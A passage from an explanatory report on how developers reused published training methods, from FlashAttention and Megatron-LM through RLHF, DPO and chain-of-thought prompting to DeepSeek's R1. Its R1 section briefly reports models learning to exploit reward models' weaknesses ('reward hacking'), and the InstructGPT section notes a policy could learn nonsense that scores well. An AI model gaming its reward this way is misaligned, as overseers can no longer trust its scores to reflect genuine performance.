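m_new = max(m, m′), ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) ℓ + e^(m′ − m_new) ℓ′.

It rescales the partial output in the same way, so the result is exact. To calculate gradients later, it recomputes the scores instead of storing them. In one test on a GPT-2 model, this raised the number of operations by 13% but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and calculation time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The extra memory grows in proportion to the text's length rather than its square.

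Dao and colleagues released the FlashAttention code. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports a further doubling in speed, with models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters training at up to 72% of an A100's maximum computing speed. Alibaba used FlashAttention for its first Qwen models, according to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023).

### Who used the released code

BigScience, a large research collaboration, trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on 384 A100 chips in a French public supercomputer. According to *BLOOM* (2022), Nvidia's Megatron-LM supplied the code for the transformer, for splitting layers across chips and for loading data, while Microsoft's DeepSpeed supplied ZeRO, the pipeline and general tools for distributed training. Nvidia and Microsoft had used the same combination to train their own 530-billion-parameter model, as *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing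 NLG 530B* (2022) describes. BigScience reached 156 trillion operations a second per chip, half the chip's maximum and close to what Nvidia had measured on its own supercomputer.

Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up Zhipu, now Z.ai, trained GLM-130B in the same year, on 768 A100s that they could use for only 60 days. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes splitting each layer four ways, as in Megatron-LM, and using DeepSpeed's code for an eight-stage pipeline. The pipeline influenced the number of layers in the model. Its first and last stages also had to hold the embeddings, so the developers gave those two stages eight layers each and the other six nine each, for a total of 70.

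Larger followers still use these tools. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training on up to 10,000 chips with software built on Megatron-LM and ZeRO's stage 1. The developers of K2-V2, an open model unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, also started from Nvidia's Megatron-LM.

### What the code added to the papers

An engineer could have written the 2019 version of Megatron-LM from the paper, since splitting the layers took only a few lines of PyTorch. The 2021 version would have been harder to write from its paper. Narayanan and colleagues noticed that all eight chips in a server were sending identical data to the next server, so they made each chip send a different eighth of it through its own network card, and the receiving server reassembled the data. Without this change, their new pipeline schedule was slower than the ordinary one for large batches, so a follower who implemented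 only the schedule and tested it at those sizes might have concluded that it didn't help.

Nvidia's code also fuses operations, so a chip does several calculations on a number before writing it back to memory. BLOOM's developers used these fused operations unchanged. Fusing one pair of operations, adding a constant and applying the nonlinear function, roughly halved the time they took.

The benefit of the code can be modest for a small model. *MAP-Neo* (2024), which describes an open Chinese and English model, reports training 7 billion parameters at 7,200 tokens a second with Nvidia's software and 6,400 without it. The team still had to modify the software to prevent numerical overflow on large datasets. Splitting the model across chips is optional at that size but necessary for a model like BLOOM.

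Code can also preserve details of a model that a paper leaves unclear. *Extending the Pre-Training of BLOOM for Improved Support of Traditional Chinese* (2023) explains that the model's developers used a version of Megatron-LM modified first by Microsoft and then by BigScience, because they wanted the architecture to match the published BLOOM exactly.

Nvidia's library stays useful because the company keeps updating it as model designs and chips change. By 2026 it could train mixtures of experts, use multi-token prediction and move a partly trained model to a different arrangement of chips. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports training speeds for DeepSeek-V3 and one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Other followers can therefore get optimized code for a DeepSeek design from Nvidia.

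### DeepSeek's own software

DeepSeek's engineers were good enough to write their own training framework, HAI-LLM, from published ideas, so the papers were more useful to them than the code. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) cites Microsoft for stage 1 of ZeRO and earlier research for DeepSeek's 16-stage pipeline.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. Because the experts were spread across eight servers, the chips would have spent about as long exchanging tokens as computing. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and designed a pipeline schedule, DualPipe, to run the remaining communication during computation. DualPipe feeds microbatches in from both ends of the pipeline, so each chip can calculate predictions for one microbatch while it sends data for the gradients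 of another, and vice versa. This also reduces idle time, but every chip has to hold two copies of its share of the parameters.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed compared with 16-bit ones. An 8-bit format can represent only 256 values, so the software scales each group of numbers to make the largest fit. If one number is far larger than the others, scaling pushes the rest towards zero. DeepSeek limited this loss of precision by using a separate scale for each group of 128 activations and each 128-by-128 block of parameters.

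Another problem was that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of accuracy when adding up 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial sums to 32-bit storage after every 128 products. It also kept sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router that chooses experts, at higher precision. On two smaller models trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

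Nvidia already offered software for 8-bit training, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) claims that no earlier open-source large model had used it. In February 2025 DeepSeek released several pieces of its software, including DeepGEMM for 8-bit multiplication, DeepEP for sending tokens to experts on other chips, and DualPipe. It did not release HAI-LLM with them.

Other developers soon used these pieces. SK Telecom, a South Korean company, used DeepEP to train A.X K1, according to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). It trained the model's successor on 512 newer chips over about 70 days and switched to an alternative called HybridEP, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

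### Other releases by followers

ByteDance published its experience with much larger clusters. *MegaScale* (2024) reports training a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 chips at 55.2% of their maximum speed, 1.34 times what ByteDance got with Megatron-LM. This measure leaves out recomputation, so it is stricter than the one Nvidia used for its 52% figure. *MegaScale-Omni* (2026) describes a production system for training models that handle images or sound as well as text.

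Reinforcement learning requires extra software because the chips have to switch between generating answers and training on them, often with several models in memory. *An Adaptive Placement and Parallelism Framework for Accelerating RLHF Training* (2023) covers which chips to put those models on, and cites two earlier open tools, Hugging Face's TRL and Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat. ByteDance later released another, verl.

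*MegaTrain* (2026) describes how to train models with more than 100 billion parameters on one chip. It keeps the parameters in the server's ordinary memory and sends them to the chip a layer at a time, loading the next layer while the chip works on the current one. This solves the memory problem, but training still requires a lot of computation. At 10^15 operations a second, one chip would take about ten years to repeat GPT-3's training. The method is therefore more useful for adapting a downloaded model than for pretraining a new one.

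### What Nvidia and Microsoft gained

Narayanan and colleagues hoped their code would let other groups train large models efficiently, and Rajbhandari and colleagues wrote about democratizing such training. Both aims also suited Nvidia's chip business and Microsoft's cloud business. Nvidia designed Megatron-LM around the connections inside and between its servers, so every developer who builds on it has another reason to stay with Nvidia. The software also helps Nvidia sell new hardware. Nvidia's 2026 report on mixtures of experts gives about three times as many tokens per second on its GB200 and GB300 systems as on the H100.

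Microsoft's benefit was less direct, since DeepSpeed could run on anyone's computers. Microsoft may still have gained cloud customers, and it needed the software for Turing-NLG anyway. Neither company has published figures showing how much it earned from giving the code away.

### Running and tuning a cluster

A follower who downloads the software still has to get a cluster working. BLOOM's developers lost one or two chips to failures each week, but they had four spare servers and saved the model every three hours. A software bug and full disks caused stoppages of 5 to 10 hours. They published a detailed log of these problems, as Meta did for OPT-175B.

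Larger clusters fail more often. At BLOOM's failure rate, a cluster of 12,288 chips would lose one every three to five hours, and a single failure can stop the whole run. Saving progress every three hours would then waste much of the work. ByteDance built tools to find the causes of failures and to deal with stragglers, chips that work but slow down all the others. MegaScale and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describe some of this, but the descriptions are less useful to a follower than the tools and the people who know how to run them. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that its developers based their training on Nvidia's code but wrote their own program to detect faults and restart the run.

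Developers also still have to do most tuning for their own hardware. SK Telecom raised A.X K1's training speed by 174% by changing how it divided the model among its chips, though part of the gain came from a poor starting point on a constrained network. For A.X K2, it cut the pipeline from 16 stages to 8 because its new chips had more memory. A competitor could copy either setting from the reports, but it would have to run the tests again if its chips or network were different.

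## Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback

A pretrained model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give examples from GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When they asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more writing assignments, a plausible continuation because one assignment often follows another on a web page. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it offered four multiple-choice answers and picked none. They chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time, so it had the ability but users couldn't rely on it.

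Between 2021 and 2022 Google, BigScience and OpenAI published ways to fix this with further training.

### Tasks rewritten as instructions

Researchers had spent years building datasets for separate language tasks, such as translating sentences or judging whether a film review is positive. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) turned 62 of these public datasets into instructions to train FLAN. They wrote ten templates for each dataset, along the lines of "Please translate this sentence to French", and used a program to fill in the examples. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of a judgment on one. They trained a Google model with 137 billion parameters on the mixture for about 60 hours, using less than 2% as many steps as pretraining.

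"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested whether its model, FLAN, had learned to follow instructions in general or only to do the tasks it was trained on. The paper sorted its datasets into 12 groups by type of task, and before testing the model on one group, it trained the model only on others. Instruction tuning without any translation datasets still raised the model's French-to-English score from 7.2 to 35.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. GPT-3 scored 21.2 without worked examples and 39.2 with them. Across 25 datasets, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 when GPT-3 was given no examples and on 10 when it was given some. Instruction tuning helped less with tasks that already amount to finishing a sentence, and FLAN beat the original model on only three of seven such tasks.

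Wei and colleagues also ran experiments that showed followers which parts of the method mattered. Results on unseen tasks kept improving as the researchers added more groups of tasks to the training. Training on the same examples without the instructions worked much worse. Instruction tuning helped models with 68 billion parameters or more, but it made models with 8 billion or fewer worse at unseen tasks.

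BigScience, the collaboration that later trained BLOOM, developed much the same method at the same time. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) describes its model T0, which started from an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, whose weights Google had released. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions answered an open call for prompts, and the collection grew to 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from unseen tasks, with about a sixteenth of the parameters. T0 also seemed less sensitive to wording. When Sanh and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten versions of a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it did little better than guessing on nine of them.

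Unlike Google's researchers, BigScience's researchers found that instruction tuning helped even a model with 3 billion parameters. They suspected that the results differed because of T5's different pretraining and their own more varied prompts, but left this for others to test. A follower who had read only Google's paper might have decided that small models weren't worth tuning. BigScience released its models and prompts, while Google published the code for building the FLAN dataset but not the 137-billion-parameter model.

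### From robot clips to language models

Public datasets mostly contain tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two categories made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A request for a short story has no single right answer, but people can say which of two stories they prefer.

OpenAI and DeepMind had already published a way to train on such judgments. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. People compared two short clips of the system's behavior and picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. *B-Pref* (2021), a later set of tests for such methods, gives the formula:

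P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₀),

where R₁ and R₀ are the total rewards that the reward model assigns to the two clips. The system then practiced to earn a high predicted reward, so people didn't have to judge every attempt. The method needed little human work. Collecting 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would have cost around $36 at the American minimum wage.

OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models in 2019 and 2020, mainly to summarize text, and published the work. Ouyang and colleagues say they followed that work closely for InstructGPT. By 2022 a well-read competitor could have put together most of the procedure without their paper, but would not have known how well the procedure worked on ordinary requests.

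### InstructGPT's three steps

OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. They wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine model answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce answers that scored higher on the reward model.

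| Step | Training prompts from contractors | Training prompts from customers | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The reward model reads a prompt x and an answer y and gives a single number, r(x, y). OpenAI broke each ranking into pairs and trained the reward model to minimize

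loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here y_w is the answer the contractor preferred and y_l is the other one. This is the 2017 formula in another form. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the model gives the contractor's choice a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. Perfect prediction isn't possible, because the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

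In the last step, OpenAI adjusted the language model π to maximize

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(z),

where π₀ is the model as it was before this step and z is text from GPT-3's pretraining data. The β term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The reward model learned from answers that resembled π₀'s, so its scores for very different answers are unreliable, and without a penalty π could learn to produce nonsense that happens to score well. OpenAI set β to 0.02. An answer that becomes 22,000 times as likely as before therefore loses about 0.2 points of reward. The γ term keeps up the model's practice at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI added it because the first versions had become worse at translation and reading comprehension, and it repaired most of the damage.

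OpenAI also published the training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), in 2017. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the model's parameters to make answers that scored better than expected more likely. A developer using PPO has to manage four models at once: the one in training, a frozen copy of π₀, the reward model, and a network that predicts the expected reward.

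The contractors preferred answers from InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 was first given worked examples. On tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should come only from the text provided, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

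OpenAI also tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. The test favored InstructGPT because the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, many of whom had written them for an earlier InstructGPT model. But InstructGPT's results against GPT-3 hardly changed with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, or with raters who had produced none of the training data.

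Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaFLOP/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A follower who already had a large pretrained model could easily supply that much computation, but would find it harder to get the human judgments.

### Replacing OpenAI's preference data

Ouyang and colleagues published their learning rates, batch sizes and values of β and γ. They also reported problems they had run into, which could save a follower several failed runs. The reward model overfitted if they trained it on the data more than once, or if they shuffled the pairs from one ranking among all the others. Reward models with 175 billion parameters were sometimes unstable, so they used one with 6 billion for every size of InstructGPT.

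OpenAI released samples of its models' answers, but not the weights, the demonstrations or the rankings. It published the guidance for the final evaluations, which told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness in most cases. But raters had put helpfulness first when they produced the training data. The instructions also changed during the project, and researchers answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. A follower who copied the published guidance would have collected somewhat different preferences from OpenAI's.

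Followers replaced the missing data in several ways. Meta paid for about 27,500 demonstrations and 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, which it released in July 2023. OpenAI's rankings amount to between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, so Meta needed roughly as many judgments as OpenAI, or more, even though it could read OpenAI's paper. Meta described its procedure in detail but did not release the comparisons.

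Groups without Meta's budget used public data. Anthropic released about 170,000 comparisons in 2022, and in 2023 more than 13,000 volunteers wrote and rated conversations for the OpenAssistant project.

Other developers used a model instead of people to rate answers. In December 2022, Anthropic published a method in which a model judged answers by a list of written principles. A year later, researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere released UltraFeedback, a collection of answers to about 64,000 prompts that GPT-4 had scored. Such ratings cost far less than people's, but a model trained on them also picks up the rater's preferences and mistakes. Before UltraFeedback, Stanford's Alpaca had similarly replaced human demonstrations with answers from an OpenAI model.

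### Direct preference optimization

PPO was still awkward to run. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University published a way to do without it, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The method, DPO, comes from solving OpenAI's objective on paper. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) goes through the steps. Leaving out the pretraining term, the best possible model for a given reward is

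π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

It makes each answer more or less likely than the starting model did, depending on the reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because that would require a sum over every possible answer. But the equation also works in reverse and gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

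The reward-model loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

loss = −average of log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x))).

At the start π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more likely, relative to π₀, than the rejected one. The developer needs two models instead of four, and π doesn't have to write any answers during training. The code resembles that for ordinary training.

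The Stanford researchers who developed DPO reported that it did as well as PPO or better, with almost no tuning. They had tested it only on fairly small models and did not know how well it would generalize to prompts unlike the training data. Larger developers have since used it, including Meta for Llama 3. DPO saves engineering work but still requires the same kind of comparison data, so it did not by itself ease the data shortage. The researchers were able to simplify OpenAI's objective only because OpenAI had published it.

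### Fully documented recipes

Many developers of open-weight models disclosed as little about post-training as OpenAI had. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, notes that the most successful models came with limited information about their data, code or recipes. Earlier open recipes had done well in tests of conversation but lagged in mathematics and in following precise instructions. The institute published everything for Tülu 3, including experiments that had failed. The recipe trains a model on demonstrations, then with DPO, and then with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

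The institute applied it to Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models and reported better average results than Meta's own post-trained versions. It also reported beating GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison with Meta is more informative because both started with the same pretrained model and differed only in post-training. Outsiders can't run that test on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models because the companies don't release the pretrained versions. When an open model scores below GPT-5, the cause could therefore be its post-training or any earlier stage.

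The institute has also published complete recipes that include pretraining. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models with up to 32 billion parameters and claims results competitive with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. *Olmo 3* (2025) adds a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and Dolci, a collection of data for every stage of post-training. The model comes close to Alibaba's Qwen3 32B on reasoning tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. This is impressive for a recipe that anyone can repeat, but Qwen3 32B was well behind the best closed models of late 2025.

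Open post-training has nearly caught up for ordinary conversation. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, writes that chat abilities stopped distinguishing models soon after ChatGPT, and that developers moved on to mathematics, then to programming and longer tasks. Lambert, who helped develop Tülu 3, expects open models to keep trailing. The leading American companies pay enormous sums for environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practices and a program checks the result. Followers know the method but are short of data, as they were with InstructGPT, and often buy the same environments later at a steep discount.

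### Did safety research speed up chatbots?

RLHF began largely as safety research. Paul Christiano led the 2017 work to find a way to train AI systems on goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI's alignment team, which worked on making AI do what people intend, later developed InstructGPT. Eight months after the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI used almost the same method for ChatGPT. Some people in AI safety think the research did more harm than good because it made language models easier to sell and left less time to solve harder problems.

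Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended this research two months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' revenue at that point, since imitating good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought other people would almost certainly have developed it by then. He also thought that without RLHF the public would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once people noticed.

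A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that RLHF was about the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. RLHF wasn't the only difference, since ChatGPT also used a newer pretrained model and was free to use through a simple website. But Christiano's claim about imitation also looks too strong. In OpenAI's tests, contractors preferred the full InstructGPT to the version trained only to imitate demonstrations about 73% of the time. It is less clear how much of that difference customers would have paid for.

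Christiano's argument that others would have developed RLHF anyway is harder to dismiss. Another commenter on the post pointed out that ChatGPT was built by the team of John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. He would probably have found RLHF or something as good. If so, the safety researchers made chatbots arrive some months or perhaps a few years earlier, though nobody has a good estimate.

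Christiano has called RLHF a "basic solution" meant to make harder alignment problems easier to work on. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* quotes this and argues that companies should now disclose more about how they use the method, so that safety researchers can track its problems and auditors can look for risks. Competitors would also learn from public disclosure, but companies could avoid that by giving the details to auditors in confidence.

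## From chain-of-thought prompting to the replication of o1

RLHF taught models to give the kind of answer people prefer, but that helps little with a long calculation, where one wrong step spoils the result. Getting models to write out their intermediate steps worked better, and Google, Stanford, OpenAI and DeepSeek published successive versions of this idea between January 2022 and February 2024. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, but kept the method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model of similar ability, and a paper on how it was trained.

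### Eight worked examples

Developers had known since GPT-3 that a model does better on a new question if its input starts with a few similar questions and their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added reasoning steps to those answers. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the question is how many he has now. The ordinary version of the answer gives only the result, 11. The new version first explains that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls, and that 5 + 6 = 11.

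The next question was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the ordinary example, the model answered 27. After the worked example, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is the correct answer.

Jason Wei, who had also led Google's work on FLAN, and his colleagues wrote eight examples with worked solutions. They tested these with Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. PaLM solved about 18% of the problems with ordinary examples and 57% with the worked ones. The previous record was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that its developers had trained on such problems and paired with a second model to check its answers. PaLM needed no extra training, and anyone could copy the eight examples from the paper.

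Wei and colleagues also tested why the method worked. When the model wrote only an equation before its answer, it did little better on GSM8K. Writing a row of dots as long as the equation, which gave it extra computation but no content, didn't help. Reasoning that came after the answer didn't help either. The exact wording mattered less. Three of the researchers each wrote their own version of the reasoning, and all three versions beat the ordinary examples by a wide margin.

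Chain-of-thought prompting improved results only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they were prompted with ordinary examples. In early 2022, few followers had a model large enough to benefit.

### From prompting to training

In March 2022 a Google team with several of the same members published a method called self-consistency. They gave a model the same problem many times and took the most common final answer. Incorrect solutions tend to reach different answers, while correct ones agree, so the right answer can be the most common even if the model finds it less than half the time. With 40 attempts per problem, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose to 74%.

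Unlike self-consistency, which leaves the model unchanged, STaR trains the model on its own reasoning. Researchers at Stanford and Google published STaR in the same month as self-consistency. The model writes out its reasoning for a set of problems, a program discards every attempt that ends in a wrong answer, and the developer trains the model on the rest and repeats the process. A 6-billion-parameter model trained this way did about as well on commonsense questions as a fine-tuned model 30 times as large.

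STaR rewards flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer as much as it rewards sound reasoning. OpenAI addressed this in "Let's Verify Step by Step" in May 2023. People labeled about 800,000 solution steps as right, wrong or neutral, and OpenAI used the labels to train a reward model that scores each step. When researchers used this model to pick the best of many solutions to each test problem, it picked a correct one for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers. OpenAI also released the labels.

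DeepSeek's contribution came in February 2024, in a paper on DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. It introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a cheaper alternative to the PPO algorithm that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and each gets a reward rᵢ. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the formula for an answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

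Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … r_G) / standard deviation of r₁ … r_G.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and the 4 right ones get a reward of 1 and the 12 wrong ones get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every answer gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. The developer therefore needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

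The full objective is the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD.

Here ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability when it was generated. The clip removes the incentive to change that ratio by more than a set amount in one round. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model, much like the penalty in InstructGPT.

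PPO predicts the reward with a network that is usually about as large as the model itself, while GRPO uses the group's average reward. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that predicting the reward is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later contradict what it has written. In a test on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO but came close after careful tuning. GRPO thus saved memory and experiments, but a richer developer could have managed with PPO.

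### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason in a chain of thought. It also published two graphs of accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. One showed accuracy rising steadily with the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising with the compute the model spent on answering. Neither graph had numbers on its compute axis. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems on its first try, while GPT-4o solved 12%.

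OpenAI's announcement of o1 did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems, how OpenAI calculated rewards or the size of the model. Customers got a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original text. OpenAI's reasons for hiding the original included competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor what the model wrote. But the announcement included a few full examples of the reasoning, in which o1 tried an idea, noticed a mistake and went back.

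Followers had therefore learned that reinforcement learning on reasoning worked, that it kept working with more compute, and roughly what the result looked like. They didn't know whether OpenAI rewarded individual steps or only final answers, or whether the model ran a hidden search through many possible solutions.

### The attempts that followed

Many outsiders guessed that o1 used tree search. Tree search divides a solution into steps, explores several possible next steps at each point and uses a second model to score how promising each branch looks. DeepMind's AlphaGo had used tree search to beat the best human Go players, and OpenAI's step-level reward model seemed able to do the scoring. In October 2024 a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described building reasoning trees and turning them into long training texts that included mistakes and corrections. In November a team at Alibaba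 used tree search for its model Marco-o1.

Stronger models soon appeared, though their developers at first explained little. On 20 November, DeepSeek let users try a preview called R1-Lite and read its raw reasoning. About a week later, Alibaba's Qwen team released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview but not a full account of its training.

In January 2025 Microsoft researchers published rStar-Math, which showed that tree search could work well with small models. Later that month Moonshot published a paper on Kimi k1.5 but did not release the weights. DeepSeek released both a paper and the weights for R1 on 20 January.

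| Date | Model | Developer | Score on AIME 2024 | What it released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 52.5% | Access through a website |
| Late November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 50.0% | Weights |
| January 2025 | rStar-Math | Microsoft | 53.3% | Paper |
| January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 77.5% | Paper |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 79.8% | Paper and weights |

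Moonshot and DeepSeek reached similar conclusions. Each trained its model to write one long chain of thought, rewarded it mainly for the final result, and did not use tree search or step-level rewards.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek made R1-Zero, the simpler of the two models it described, by applying reinforcement learning to its pretrained V3 model without first showing it any examples of good reasoning. It instructed the model only to think before answering and to mark the thinking and the answer.

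The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and to keeping to the required format. To check accuracy, a program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or ran the code for a programming problem on a set of tests. DeepSeek avoided a trained reward model because in large runs the model being trained learned to exploit the reward model's weaknesses, which is known as reward hacking. Using fixed rules also saved memory, because GRPO then requires only the model in training and the reference model, while PPO requires four models.

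Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. In the first version of the paper, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives a final score of 77.9%, or 86.7% with self-consistency.

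The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, though nobody told it to write more. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" hardly appeared early on, came up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as reasoning the model developed by itself.

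That description is too strong. It seems more likely that reinforcement learning greatly increased the model's use of habits it already had. DeepSeek reported that V3's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the model had already seen many examples of step-by-step reasoning. In March 2025, researchers in Singapore reported that V3's base model sometimes corrected itself in this way before any reinforcement learning.

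This would also explain why the size of the starting model mattered. DeepSeek first tried a 7-billion-parameter model and a mixture of experts with 16 billion, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers became repetitive as they got longer. The method worked with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. A follower who had tested it only on small models could easily have given up.

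### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages:

| Stage | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 afterwards | AlpacaEval 2.0 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
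| 1. Cold start | Fine-tuned V3's base model on thousands of readable chains of thought | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| 2. Reasoning | Reinforcement learning with fixed rules, plus a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| 3. Broader examples | Fine-tuned on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| 4. Preferences | Reinforcement learning with fixed rules and reward models | 79.8% | 87.6% |

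AlpacaEval uses another model to judge answers to everyday requests. The table shows that R1's extra stages made it a far better assistant but left its mathematics score less than two points above R1-Zero's.

The examples for the cold start came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept solutions with correct answers, and people rewrote some of them in a more natural style. V3 then rewrote others in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek calls the resulting chatty first-person reasoning a design choice and warns that it might lead users to trust the model too much.

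In the third stage, the model from the second stage generated several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. This is close to STaR, but on a much larger scale.

In the last stage, DeepSeek brought back the trained reward models it had avoided earlier, because no fixed rule can judge whether an answer is helpful. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, argues that this was feasible only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. Even so, DeepSeek used these rewards in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. With more steps of this kind, the model's reward kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell.

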